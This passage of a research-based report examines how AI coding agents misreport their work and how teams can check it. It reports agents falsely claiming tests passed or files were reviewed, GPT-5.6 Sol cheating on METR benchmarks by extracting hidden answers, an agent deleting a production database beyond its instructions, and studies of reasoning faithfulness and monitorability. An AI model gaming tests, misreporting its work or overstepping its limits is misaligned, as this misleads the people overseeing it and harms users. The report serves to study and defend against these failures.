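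Pang and colleagues call it self-attested completion when the agent that performed an action also declares it a success based on an intermediate signal. At MewDesign, for example, a deployment service once accepted a request before the running system had changed. The company now requires evidence of which version is running and whether it is healthy. For test releases, it also requires a check of something a user would see.

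A health check is not enough if it covers the wrong version. In one session that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent pushed a fix and reported production "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result was for an older commit and the new build hadn't started. In another session, the agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had pushed its work to a different repository from the one the pull request used.

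An agent can also test one version of its code and deliver another. In four of the six unsupported reports in one part of *AgentSWE*, an agent claimed that code worked or had passed checks, although the final version of that code, or of the relevant part, had never run. GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a file that differed from every version it had run.

Asking a second agent to review the diff doesn't remove the problem, because that agent may misreport its review. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* tested 12 models on reviews of documents and code, including a decision on whether a payments service was ready for release. In 67.9% of runs, the agent didn't open every file it had been asked to review, even though reading a single line counted as opening a file. In 80.4% of those runs, the final report either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unopened files. Agents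 that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

Complaints about false reports made up 22.58% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues found. In Yang and colleagues' cases, dealing with a false report took a median of three further user turns and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time after the report. The averages were higher, at 4.3 turns and 12.7 minutes, because a few cases took very long. These times exclude the user's reading and checking between messages, and the sample contains only false reports that a user noticed.

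### Why passing checks can mislead

A passing test is useful evidence only if the reviewer knows which version it ran on and what it could detect. At MewDesign, a new commit arrived after the team had tested and approved an earlier version. The CI results on the replacement pull request were still for an earlier state of the code, so the review agent stopped instead of reusing them. This is a single episode reported by the system's designers, but it shows how a pull request can still display a passing result after the code has changed.

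A test can also run on the right version but check too little. One agent in Yang and colleagues' study tested a plugin with a mock client, a simple stand-in for the real program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but the plugin hung on the next real attempt. Each task in the *SWE-Gate* (2026) benchmark comes with a repair that fixes the reported bug and passes its test but breaks a separate engineering requirement. The invoice fix's new test also checks too little, since it covers two customers with accounts but doesn't cover guests.

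Even widely used tests accept many faulty fixes. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) discusses SWE-ABS, a project that wrote stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified. These rejected 2,184 of 11,041 submissions that had passed the original tests, or about one in five. Some of those rejections may be unfair. Before the main evaluation, the project had to revise or remove new tests for 53 of the 500 bugs because the tests required behavior specific to the reference fix.

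Human reviewers reject even more. In March, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 agent-written pull requests without knowing who had written them. METR estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the fixes that pass the tests. The estimate allows for the maintainers' strictness, since they accepted only 68% of the human fixes that their projects had merged. They rejected some of the agents' fixes for style and others because the code broke something else or didn't fix the bug. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the agents couldn't revise their work after feedback, so current agents in ordinary use may do better.

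### How cheating changed GPT-5.6 Sol's score

Agents sometimes pass a test by getting around it. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

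METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task prohibits. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
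|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates differ so much partly because the cheating affected long tasks, which largely determine where a model's success rate falls below half. When METR left out the cheating attempts, it had no data for several informative tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

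The same set of passes supports an estimate of 11 hours or one of more than 270, depending on how the model obtained them. Somebody had to detect the cheating before METR could choose how to score it. METR says prompts and task wording can affect the rate of cheating, so the result doesn't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work. Ordinary projects usually keep their tests in the repository, so the diff would show if an agent weakened a test. But if an agent read the expected answers and wrote code to produce only those, the only sign might be some oddly specific code.

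### Why agents' pull requests fail

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents opened in popular public projects. Maintainers merged 71% of them overall, with rates from 43% for GitHub Copilot to 83% for Codex. They merged 84% of documentation changes, the highest rate for any type of change, compared with 64% of bug fixes and 55% of performance improvements. Unmerged pull requests tended to be larger, and each additional failed check was associated with about 15% lower odds of a merge.

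The researchers also read a sample of 600 rejected pull requests, of which 562 were still available, and gave each one a main reason.

| Main reason for rejection | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| No meaningful human review | 228 |
| Duplicate of other work | 142 |
| Failed build or tests | 99 |
| Incorrect or incomplete code | 34 |
| Unwanted feature | 24 |
| Other | 35 |

Reviewers rarely rejected a pull request mainly because they found the code wrong or incomplete. The rest of the code wasn't necessarily right, since in the largest group nobody recorded an opinion about it. The second-largest group was duplicates, which can be good code, and a reviewer has to look beyond the diff to learn that somebody has already done the work. The sample was balanced across the five agents instead of coming mostly from the busiest ones, so these proportions don't describe all rejected pull requests. Alam,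 Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, studied bug fixes from the same collection and needed 12 categories to sort the reasons for 326 failures.

A merge doesn't show that the change did what the agent claimed, either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) measured 30 merged performance fixes by agents. Eighteen met the study's criterion for delivering the improvement, while nine had no significant gain or made the program slower. In 17 of 28 fixes, the accompanying tests also passed on the old code. This is normal for tests that check whether the program still gives the same answers, but those tests can't show that it runs faster. Only one in nine of the agents' performance fixes included a performance test.

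### Descriptions that don't match the code

*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared the descriptions of 23,247 agent pull requests with their diffs. Its score is based on whether the description's length suits the size of the change, whether the file types it mentions changed, and whether its wording fits the kind of task. The score flagged 406 pull requests (1.7%) as clearly inconsistent. In a check against human labels, about a quarter of its flags were wrong and it missed 45% of the real mismatches, so 1.7% is only a rough estimate.

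People then sorted 432 partial or complete mismatches by type. In 45.4%, the description claimed changes that weren't in the diff, and in 22.0% it left out significant ones.

Maintainers merged 28.3% of the flagged pull requests, compared with 80.0% of the others. Many of the flagged ones may have been unfinished, so the low merge rate doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers spot false descriptions and reject them. More than half of the flagged pull requests came from Copilot, and maintainers merged only 3.4% of those. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty diffs and for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". The difference in merge rates remained after they controlled for the agent, the task type and the size of the change, but they don't claim that the mismatch caused the rejections.

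*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also found that agents' descriptions were generally consistent with their diffs. In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), agents and people were scored on how well their descriptions matched the code. Agents did slightly better on messages for single commits (0.72 against 0.68) and slightly worse on summaries of whole pull requests (0.86 against 0.88).

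These results seem to conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that 37% of work reports contained a false or unsupported claim. The main difference is probably what each study checked the agents' claims against. A description of the invoice fix could match the diff exactly but also say that all the tests passed, when the guest checkout tests never ran. Comparing the description with the diff would miss this false claim, because the diff contains no test results. The pull request studies couldn't check such claims against a log because their shared dataset contains no session transcripts, as *Between the Commits* (2026) notes. The dataset also ends on 1 August 2025, so it covers agents that are now more than a year old.

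### An audit trail for the invoice fix

Microsoft lists six records as the minimum audit trail for an agent's contribution. For the invoice fix, they might look like this.

| Record | In the invoice fix | What the team can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | An issue: "Anyone can read an invoice by changing the number in its address" | Whether the team meant guests to lose access |
| Inspectable plan | "Require a login and check that the account placed the order. Assumes every order has an account." | What the agent assumed, and whether anyone could have objected before the edit |
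| Bounded changeset | One branch with one commit: three lines and a test | Which edit broke the links |
| Automated evidence | A CI run on that commit: 212 tests passed, 14 guest checkout tests skipped | Whether the guest tests passed or never ran |
| Human judgment | Approval from the developer responsible for login code | Whether anyone who knew about guest orders saw the change |
| Clear outcome | Merged on 3 March, reverted on 17 March | How long guests were locked out, and whether they still are |

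After the guest's complaint, Microsoft would have the team ask whether there was a visible plan, whether the right people reviewed the change, whether the checks matched the risk, and whether the records are good enough to reconstruct what happened. With all six records, the team can answer the first three questions in a few minutes. There was a plan, and its last sentence was wrong. The developer who approved it knew the login code, but nobody asked the people responsible for checkout. The checks didn't match the risk because the relevant tests never ran. The team can now give CI a payment key for testing and send future invoice changes to the checkout developers as well.

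If the plan is missing, the team can still see that the three lines require an account, but can't tell whether the agent overlooked guests or somebody decided to exclude them. If the CI record is missing too, the reviewer looks careless, although she may have approved the change because she had received a message that every test had passed. Without the record of her approval, the team doesn't know whether a person looked at the change. If the issue is also gone, the team can't be sure that the change was a regression, because requiring an account might have been its purpose.

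The trail should also record when each part was written, so that nobody mistakes a plan added after the edit for one that a person could have reviewed beforehand. Even then, all six records might omit that the agent switched off caching on the staging server, and a developer who tests the revert there may wonder why the pages load slowly. Microsoft says a trail can also include uploaded logs and an organization's audit events, but its minimum list doesn't require a record of the commands an agent ran. The minimum should include that record for any agent that can reach anything outside the repository.

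### Long logs, secrets and records nobody reads

Few reviewers will read a log of several hundred tool calls, and an automatic summary may omit the parts that matter. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes a project that linked session logs to its issues and found that AI-written summaries shortened or obscured the agent's decisions. It suggests instructing the agent to preserve critical decisions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that log viewers can become more readable by hiding repeated attempts that a reviewer needs to see.

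Having a program check the agent's claims against the full log may work better. Yang and colleagues built such a detector with GPT-6 Astra, using the types of false claim they had found. On 409 reports, it caught 87% of the false claims, and 91% of its alarms agreed with the researchers' labels. The same model caught 60% when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. In one report, an agent claimed to have built infinite scrolling, and the detector flagged that the page had a "Load more" button instead. Some alarms were pedantic, such as one that flagged an agent for not confirming that a file existed when a successful installation normally creates it. The detector still needs testing on private company projects, because all the sessions came from public repositories.

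The risk of exposing secrets is more serious. In Dhuri's experiment, one agent printed four API keys during a run, and attaching that log to a public pull request would publish them. SWE-chat used one tool to remove credentials and another to remove personal information before releasing its sessions. A team can do the same, store the full log where only its members can read it, and link to it from the pull request. Scanners can miss secrets, which is another reason not to give the agent credentials it doesn't need.

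It's less clear whether reviewers would use these records. Developers interviewed for *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026) disagreed about whether seeing the history of a colleague's work with an AI would affect their review. *Tracybot* (2026), which describes a tool that lets a developer click on a line of code and read the conversation behind it, cites an eye-tracking study in which some reviewers used the prompt to guide their review. The study suggests that some reviewers will use a record if it is easy to reach, but it doesn't show that they find more mistakes.

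A log can be worth keeping even if nobody reads it before the merge. After the guest's complaint, a developer has a specific question and can search thousands of lines for "guest" or the name of the staging server. She may still have to judge whether the agent's stated reasons are its real ones, but the commands and their results don't depend on that. Before the merge, a reviewer needs much less. Yang and colleagues recommend that a report include what the agent checked, under what conditions, and what remains unchecked. For the invoice fix, two sentences would have been enough: "212 tests passed, but the 14 guest checkout tests didn't run because there was no payment key. I haven't checked orders without an account."

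## Does an agent's stated reasoning explain its actions?

A log shows which commands an agent ran, but a developer investigating a bad change usually also wants to know why it ran them. In the login fix, the agent may have considered and dismissed the possibility that the tests were out of date, or it may never have considered it. The developer can often find text that seems to answer the question, but how far she should trust it depends on who wrote it, when, and for whom.

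### Four texts that look alike

The quotations in this table are invented.

| Text | Who writes it, and when | In the login fix |
|---|---|---|
| Raw chain of thought | The model, before and between its actions | "Tests want 30, code has 60. Could the tests be old? Probably not. Change the code." |
| Summary of the chain of thought | Another program, usually a second model, from the raw text | "Comparing the session limits and choosing a fix." |
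| Progress message | The model, between actions, for the person watching | "The session limit doesn't match the tests. Editing auth.ts." |
| Explanation afterwards | The model, when it finishes or when somebody asks | "I assumed the tests were correct. I should have checked the project's history." |

Only the raw text contains the doubt about the tests. The explanation sounds the most candid, but the model wrote it after the developer complained, when the mistake was already obvious.

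### What the tools show

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives developers the raw chain of thought of the models it hosts. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, no setting returns it. A harness can request a summary, which a different model writes. On current models such as Claude Opus 5.5, the reasoning text is empty unless the harness requests that summary. The earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models return a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026).

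Several recent Claude models also write progress updates between tool calls, telling the person watching what they have found and what they will do next. The harness receives these updates as summaries too. If it also requests summaries of the model's reasoning, both arrive in the same format, so a developer can't tell which text summarizes reasoning and which was written as an update for her. The models write fewer updates in long chains of tool calls, where a supervisor probably needs them most.

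OpenAI similarly provides reasoning summaries on request, according to its *Reasoning models*, and uses a "commentary" label to separate interim messages from the final answer. Codex users can change the level of detail in the summaries or turn them off with settings listed in OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*. Another setting displays raw reasoning if the model supplies it, and is off by default, according to OpenAI's sample configuration file, *示例配置*. Turning it on has no effect for OpenAI's hosted models, but it matters for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to return the raw reasoning from one of those.

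The companies give only brief reasons. Anthropic writes that summaries keep the benefits of thinking "while preventing misuse", and that omitting the summaries lets the answer start sooner. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, a guide from the time of the o3 model, says OpenAI shows only summaries "for safety". Both phrases are vague, but one plausible worry is that competitors would train their own models on the full reasoning. Anthropic's newer models may also refuse to write out their reasoning in the answer, a refusal labeled "reasoning_extraction".

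A summary can lose information. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but outsiders can't compare them with the originals. In the invented example, a summary could accurately describe the agent's approach and still leave out "Could the tests be old?", the sentence a reviewer most needs.

### Testing whether reasoning is faithful

Researchers call a model's stated reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer or action. They can't observe this directly, so they often introduce something meant to influence the model and check whether the stated reasoning mentions it.

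In a typical hint experiment, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, and it picks A. They then ask the same question with a hint that points to B, such as a remark that a professor favors B. If the model now picks B, the hint has probably changed its answer, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Suppose the hint changes the model's answer on 40 of 100 questions, and the model mentions the hint in eight of those cases. Its score is 20%.

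Anthropic ran experiments of this kind in 2025. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarizes the result: reasoning models acknowledged relying on the hint less than 20% of the time. In the login fix, the equivalent would be an agent that defends a 30-minute limit as good security practice when it had copied the number from the tests. A reviewer might find the argument convincing and never check where the number came from.

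These scores have a narrow meaning. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) notes that its experiment checks only whether a model mentions one planted cue, although many other factors may affect the answer. The rates also changed with the instructions given to the model that graded the reasoning. The paper found that reasoning models acknowledged cues much more often than older models, but it warns that this doesn't make them highly faithful. All these results come from artificial questions given to models that are now well over a year old.

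Researchers can also alter the reasoning instead of the question. *RFEval* (2026) inserts reasoning that argues for a wrong answer and checks whether the model follows it. A model that follows it gets the question wrong but counts as faithful, because the inserted text determined its answer. After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, *RFEval* found almost no relation between accuracy and faithfulness (a correlation of 0.09, which could easily be due to chance). A team therefore can't assume from a model's high scores on coding tests that its reasoning explains its actions.

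Monitorability, a related property, is whether someone reading the reasoning can detect what they are looking for, such as a plan to skip a security check. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work showing that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it omits important factors. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, reports that the new model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

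### What coding agents get wrong in their reasoning

A reviewer may care more about whether the reasoning is true than whether it is faithful. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked whether the reasoning was true in 400 runs by four open-weight models, two from DeepSeek and two from the Qwen family, on 100 programming tasks. They chose open-weight models because the raw reasoning of commercial models is usually hidden.

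A language model extracted every checkable claim about the task, such as a statement about what a function returns, and found about 191 per run. An agent then compared each claim with the original code, the task description and the libraries' documentation. The researchers checked a sample of the agent's verdicts by hand and estimate that at least 9.6% of all the claims were false.

The agents understood their instructions better than they understood the code. The checking agent rejected 5.5% of the claims about what the task required, 13.5% of those about how the existing code worked and 14.7% of those about what a proposed fix would achieve. Most of the confirmed errors were wrong descriptions of something real. Just 11.3% were references to the wrong thing or to something that doesn't exist, so a reviewer who only looks up function names will miss nearly all the errors.

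In one task, an agent had to reserve certain forum tags for privileged users. In its reasoning, it considered whether the comparison between tags should be case-sensitive and settled on "Probably exact." But the forum converts every tag to lower case before storing it, so an ordinary user could type LOCKED and create the reserved tag "locked". The benchmark's tests don't cover this bug. Someone who noticed the agent's guess and checked how the forum stores tags would have found it.

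It is hard to know which of an agent's statements to check, because false claims are common even in runs that succeed. Failed runs contained about 25 false claims on average and successful runs about 18, and 96.7% of the successful runs had at least one. Agents often discover such an error later, or write code that doesn't depend on it. Wang and colleagues traced the defects in 188 failed patches and linked 127 of the patches to false claims, but only about one in 26 of the false claims in the failed runs was linked to a defect.

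They then replayed the failed runs up to the moment before submission, told the agent that one of the linked claims was wrong, and let it revise its work. It fixed the linked defect in 162 of 182 replays, changing a median of 13 lines. Only 21 of these replays solved the whole task, because other defects remained or the tests didn't cover the one the agent had fixed.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the false claims caused the defects, but this goes somewhat beyond the evidence. A message explaining that the forum stores tags in lower case would help an agent fix the bug even if its earlier guess had not caused it. The researchers also already knew the defects when they searched for the claims behind them. A stronger test would give the same message to agents that had made the same mistake without stating the false belief. The replays do show that correcting a relevant claim is a good way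 to get a defect fixed.

In the other 61 failed patches, the researchers found no false claim that led directly to a defect. In one of them, the agent correctly listed a function among those it had to move to a new file, but then deleted it from the old file and never added it to the new one. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would have found nothing wrong.

Sound observations can also lead to a bad decision. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that language-model agents carried out the decisions they stated, but failed to draw the right conclusions from their own reasoning. The apparent mismatch between stated and actual decisions depended heavily on the method of measurement, varying about tenfold between reading the decision from an explicit label and inferring it from the agent's wording.

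### The PocketOS confession

After the PocketOS agent deleted the company's production database, the founder asked it to explain itself. Crane describes the reply as a written confession that listed the safety rules the agent had broken. Freedom of the Press Foundation quotes the agent as writing "I guessed instead of verifying". The agent also wrote that it hadn't understood what it was doing.

The model generated its confession as a reply to a new question, whereas a person who confesses normally remembers what they did and why. By then, the conversation presumably contained the rules, the deletion request and a question from an upset customer. Another model that had played no part in the deletion could probably have written much the same confession from that conversation. Anyone with the transcript could test this by giving it to another model and asking the same question.

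The agent may have been able to consult some of its earlier reasoning. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Opus 4.6 keeps reasoning from earlier turns by default, if the harness has turned reasoning on and passes the earlier reasoning back. If that reasoning exists, it is better evidence than the confession, because the model wrote it before anyone knew that something had gone wrong. The doubts raised by the hint experiments would still apply to it.

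Parts of the confession are easy to check. Railway agrees that nobody asked for the deletion, and a complete log would show whether the agent had looked up what the volume contained. But the only evidence that the agent guessed the deletion would affect staging alone is its own statement. It could have issued the same commands without generating anything about which system the volume belonged to. It could also have issued them after misreading an identifier, or by repeating a common routine of deleting a broken resource and recreating it.

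The difference matters when the company decides what to change. If the agent misread an identifier, clearer names might help. If it never considered production at all, a warning from the hosting service during the deletion might work better. A company that believed the confession might add a rule against guessing, but PocketOS already had one.

### Better evidence of cause

The log of actions is the best place to start because it can rule out explanations. At Replit, for example, a full log would show whether the data had disappeared before the agent ran the command it blamed. A log is less useful when competing explanations involve the same commands. Asking another model to find the decisive mistake doesn't solve this. Wang and colleagues cite research on groups of cooperating agents, where language models identified the responsible step less than 15% of the time.

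Investigators could learn more about why the agent acted by rebuilding the PocketOS task with worthless data and a harmless copy of the hosting service, then running the agent 50 times. Suppose it deletes the volume in 20 runs. They then add the word "production" to the volume's name, change nothing else, and see two deletions in another 50 runs. The unclear name evidently contributed, whatever the agent writes about its motives. If adding a second rule against guessing instead leaves the number near 20, the rule does little to prevent the deletions.

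Rerunning a rebuilt version of the task can't establish what happened in the original run, because the same model can act differently each time and the rebuilt task may lack some detail that mattered. But repeated runs directly measure which changes make another deletion less likely, which is mainly what a team needs to know to prevent one.

Qu and colleagues tested overeager agents this way, showing that Claude Code overstepped because the stated limits had been removed from its prompt. They didn't need to ask the agent why. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) applied a similar method to ten combinations of models and harnesses. It withheld the evidence that should have decided whether an agent acted, and found that agents sometimes acted anyway. The agents responded more when the requester contradicted the evidence than when the evidence was missing.

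An agent can therefore cite a record as its reason for an action it would have taken without the record. The paper measured whether the available evidence supported an action, not what the model relied on internally. For most bugs, 50 reruns aren't worth the effort, and a developer can simply fix the code. Reruns make more sense after a serious incident or for a mistake that agents keep repeating.

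### What reviewers can use it for

Reading an agent's reasoning can be useful because it sometimes contains errors and intentions that the diff doesn't show. In another of Wang and colleagues' runs, an agent wrote a replacement for a standard JavaScript array function and left in a flaw that can make the function appear as an extra item in some loops. Its reasoning included the remark "tests won't check", which was a useful warning because the patch passed the tests. *Mind the GAP* (2026) proposes an automatic signal for similar cases, where an agent mentions a risk in its reasoning but makes a forbidden tool call anyway.

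The argument against relying on an agent's stated reasoning is that people become less suspicious when it sounds careful. The reasoning may leave out what actually influenced the agent, as in the hint experiments, or show no sign of a defect introduced during editing. After reading two pages of sensible analysis, a reviewer may feel that she has checked the code, even though she has only checked the agent's description of it.

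Both arguments are sound, and they support using the reasoning to find problems but not to rule them out. If the reasoning contains "probably", "should be fine" or a remark about what the tests cover, the reviewer has something specific to check. If it contains nothing like that, she should still review the code as thoroughly as she would have without the reasoning. She only needs to follow up on false statements that the final diff depends on.

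She can do this without knowing whether the reasoning is faithful. "The forum compares tags exactly" is a claim about the forum, so she can check it against the code whether or not it influenced the agent. Faithfulness matters when someone wants to draw conclusions about the agent itself, such as whether it meant to bypass a control. The team can use the stated reasoning to decide what to investigate, but it needs logs or repeated runs to support the conclusion. An explanation written after an accident is also useful only as a list of possibilities to test.

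Most of this evidence comes from raw reasoning, which teams that use Claude or OpenAI's hosted models don't see. Nobody has shown that a summary of that reasoning would have kept the words "Probably exact". Those teams would do better to require a list of assumptions in the plan or the pull request. The agent may leave out the assumption that matters, so the list can't replace a review. But each item gives the reviewer something to verify.

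## What do the failures cost in code quality and security?

It's hard to say how many bugs result from a missing plan, excess access or hidden reasoning, because most studies compare agents' code with people's, or projects before and after they adopted an agent. A team that lets agents start without a plan may also skip tests and merge without review, so any of these habits, or the model itself, could explain worse code.

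In the studies, agents' code seems to need more bug fixes than people's code, and it probably contains somewhat more security weaknesses. Agents also produce changes faster than people can review them.

### How much agent-written code developers keep

The session logs in *SWE-chat* show which lines an agent wrote and which of those the developer committed. The first release, in April 2026, had 6,000 sessions, and 44% of the agents' code was committed. By September the dataset had almost 18,000 sessions, and the share had risen to 59%. Agents may have improved, but the sample also changed. The number of repositories grew from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 69%.

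The survival rate, the share of agent-written code that developers keep, is an imperfect measure of quality. Developers deleted about 30% of what the agents wrote, but some of that code may have worked and belonged to a feature they no longer wanted. They may also have kept bad code. They kept more (65%) in vibe coding sessions, where the agent wrote over 99% of the committed code, but this could be because the code was better or because they checked it less. The survival rate is also probably too high, because developers who abandon all of an agent's work don't commit the session's log.

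Developers also put a lot of effort into steering agents. In Claude Code sessions, they pushed back after about 46% of prompts. Tang and colleagues found only about five complaints per 100 user turns on the command line, partly in the same logs. Much of this gap comes from different definitions, since the 46% also includes cases where a developer changes her mind. It is therefore a better measure of how much steering agents need than of how often they fail. *SWE-chat* used a small language model to apply the labels, and in a test the model agreed with people 79% of the time on whether a prompt was pushback.

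### Security weaknesses

*SWE-chat* ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known risky patterns, on the code before and after each commit and counted the new security findings. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) did the same in 182 open-source projects that used agents regularly between May 2025 and May 2026. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) used simpler text patterns to look for eight kinds of security weakness in pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025.

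| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *SWE-chat* | Vibe-coded commits and commits written entirely by people | 0.47 against 0.12 new findings per 1,000 lines |
| Xia and Miller | Agents' and people's commits, allowing for differences between projects | Agents: 1.14 times as many findings per line, and 1.51 times as many severe ones |
| Kraishan | Agents' and people's pull requests | A suspicious pattern in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's |

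The *SWE-chat* gap is nearly fourfold, but findings were rare in both groups, at about one per 2,100 vibe-coded lines and one per 8,300 human-written lines. A third of the findings came from one rule, which flags CI workflows that refer to an outside component by a movable label. The component's owner could later point that label at different code. This is a weakness, but if developers mostly ask agents to set up new workflows, part of the gap reflects the task. Commits that people and agents wrote together had about one finding per 6,700 lines, close to the rate for people alone. Human involvement may have helped, or developers may have vibe-coded the kinds of projects where such weaknesses are common.

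Xia and Miller's comparison is stronger because it adjusts for the project and the amount of code changed. Their estimate for severe findings is fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.33 to 1.70. They also found 1.15 times as many severe known vulnerabilities in the outside packages that agents' commits introduced.

Kraishan found the opposite, mainly because people more often left credentials in the code (2.2% of pull requests, against 0.9% for agents). But Codex wrote about three fifths of the agents' pull requests, so the result mostly describes Codex in mid-2025. Of Claude Code's pull requests, 9.5% contained a suspicious pattern. Its pull requests were also much larger, with a median of 495 changed lines against 52 for people, so each had more lines that could match. When Kraishan counted matches per line, the differences between each agent and people were negligible.

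These tools flag suspicious patterns that may not be real vulnerabilities, and they miss some vulnerabilities entirely. They might well fail to detect that strangers can open a customer's invoice, because the code that displays the invoice can look normal. They also can't count the databases an agent deletes or the credentials an attacker steals through the agent.

### Later repairs

Xia and Miller also followed each line of code after it was merged. Later commits changed or removed agents' lines about as often as people's. The estimated rate was 11% higher for agents, but the confidence interval ran from 15% lower to 45% higher.

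Agents' and people's lines differed more in why they were changed. Corrective commits, which are mostly bug fixes, changed agents' lines at a 49% higher rate than people's (interval 5% to 112%). After 180 days, these commits had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's.

Some of the difference may come from how agents describe their work. Xia and Miller classified commits by their messages and the files they changed, and agents made close to half of the bug fixes to lines that agents had written. If agents call a change a "fix" more readily than people do, their code will seem to need more fixing. The classifications agreed closely with one researcher's labels on 100 commits, but a misleading message could have led the researcher to the same wrong label.

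The result most relevant to the workflow failures is that projects that merged more pull requests without review also had more later changes to agents' lines, relative to people's. When the share merged without review was 10 percentage points higher, that relative rate of changes was about 6% higher. This is weak evidence that skipping review causes the extra work. The result was barely significant, and all six project characteristics in the model together explained only 6% of the variation between projects. Projects that skip review may also have other poor practices.

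*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that didn't, to estimate how the adopters would have developed without it. Adopters added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from automated code analysis rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and both stayed high. More code brings more of both, but complexity rose significantly even after the researchers allowed for the projects' pace of development.

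This design is better than simply comparing projects before and after adoption. But the projects adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, so the study provides little evidence about current agents. It also can't show whether an approved plan would have kept the code simpler.

### Errors that nobody sees

A program can pass a security scan and still give its users wrong answers. Columbia DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, built more than 15 applications with five tools, including Claude, Cursor and Replit, and sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns. The agents:

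- misread requests about layout and appearance
- lost track of an application's current state, such as the order of a list
- got business rules wrong
- mishandled stored data
- called outside services incorrectly
- introduced security vulnerabilities
- repeated code instead of reusing it
- lost track of how larger projects fit together
- hid errors from the user

In its introduction to the series, Columbia DAPLab names business rules and error handling as the most serious and common problems, because these failures are often silent. For example, if a shop gives 10% off orders over $40, an agent might write code that instead takes 10% off each item over $40. A customer who buys three $20 items would then pay $60 instead of $54. The program wouldn't crash, and she might never notice the overcharge.

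In another example, a journal application was supposed to summarize each entry. The agent used a placeholder instead of asking for a real API key, so every request to the outside service failed. The application then displayed "Today was a good day…" whatever the user had written.

A plan stating the discount rule and a list of assumptions mentioning the placeholder key would probably have exposed these two errors, but Columbia DAPLab didn't test such remedies. It also didn't report failure rates or have human programmers build the same applications. The tests date from November 2025, and newer agents may make fewer of these mistakes.

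### More code for the same reviewers

A careful reviewer might have caught the discount error, but agents leave reviewers less time for each change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

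By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. Only part of this increase came from AI. The researchers' preferred estimate, which compares developers with their colleagues in the same month, is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46.

The number of pull requests at the company rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Someone who approved a pull request without comment may still have read the code carefully, but we can't tell from the records.

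Two other papers give some evidence that AI-assisted code gets little review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that, across 224 organizations, people reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so it may come from a few prolific people rather than from AI use in general.

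A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows what happens when output doubles but review time stays the same. Suppose a team merges 100 changes a month, 5% of them contain a defect, and its reviewers have 50 hours in total. The team later reverts one in five defective changes.

| | Before | After output doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Changes merged | 100 | 200 |
| Share with a defect | 5% | 5% |
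| Changes with a defect | 5 | 10 |
| Reviewer hours | 50 | 50 |
| Review time per change | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Reverts | 1 | 2 |
| Share of changes reverted | 1% | 1% |

The number of defects doubles even though the code is no worse on average. If the changes also get bigger, reviewers spend even less time on each line. At the company, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. With the invented review times, review would drop from 51 seconds per line to 15.

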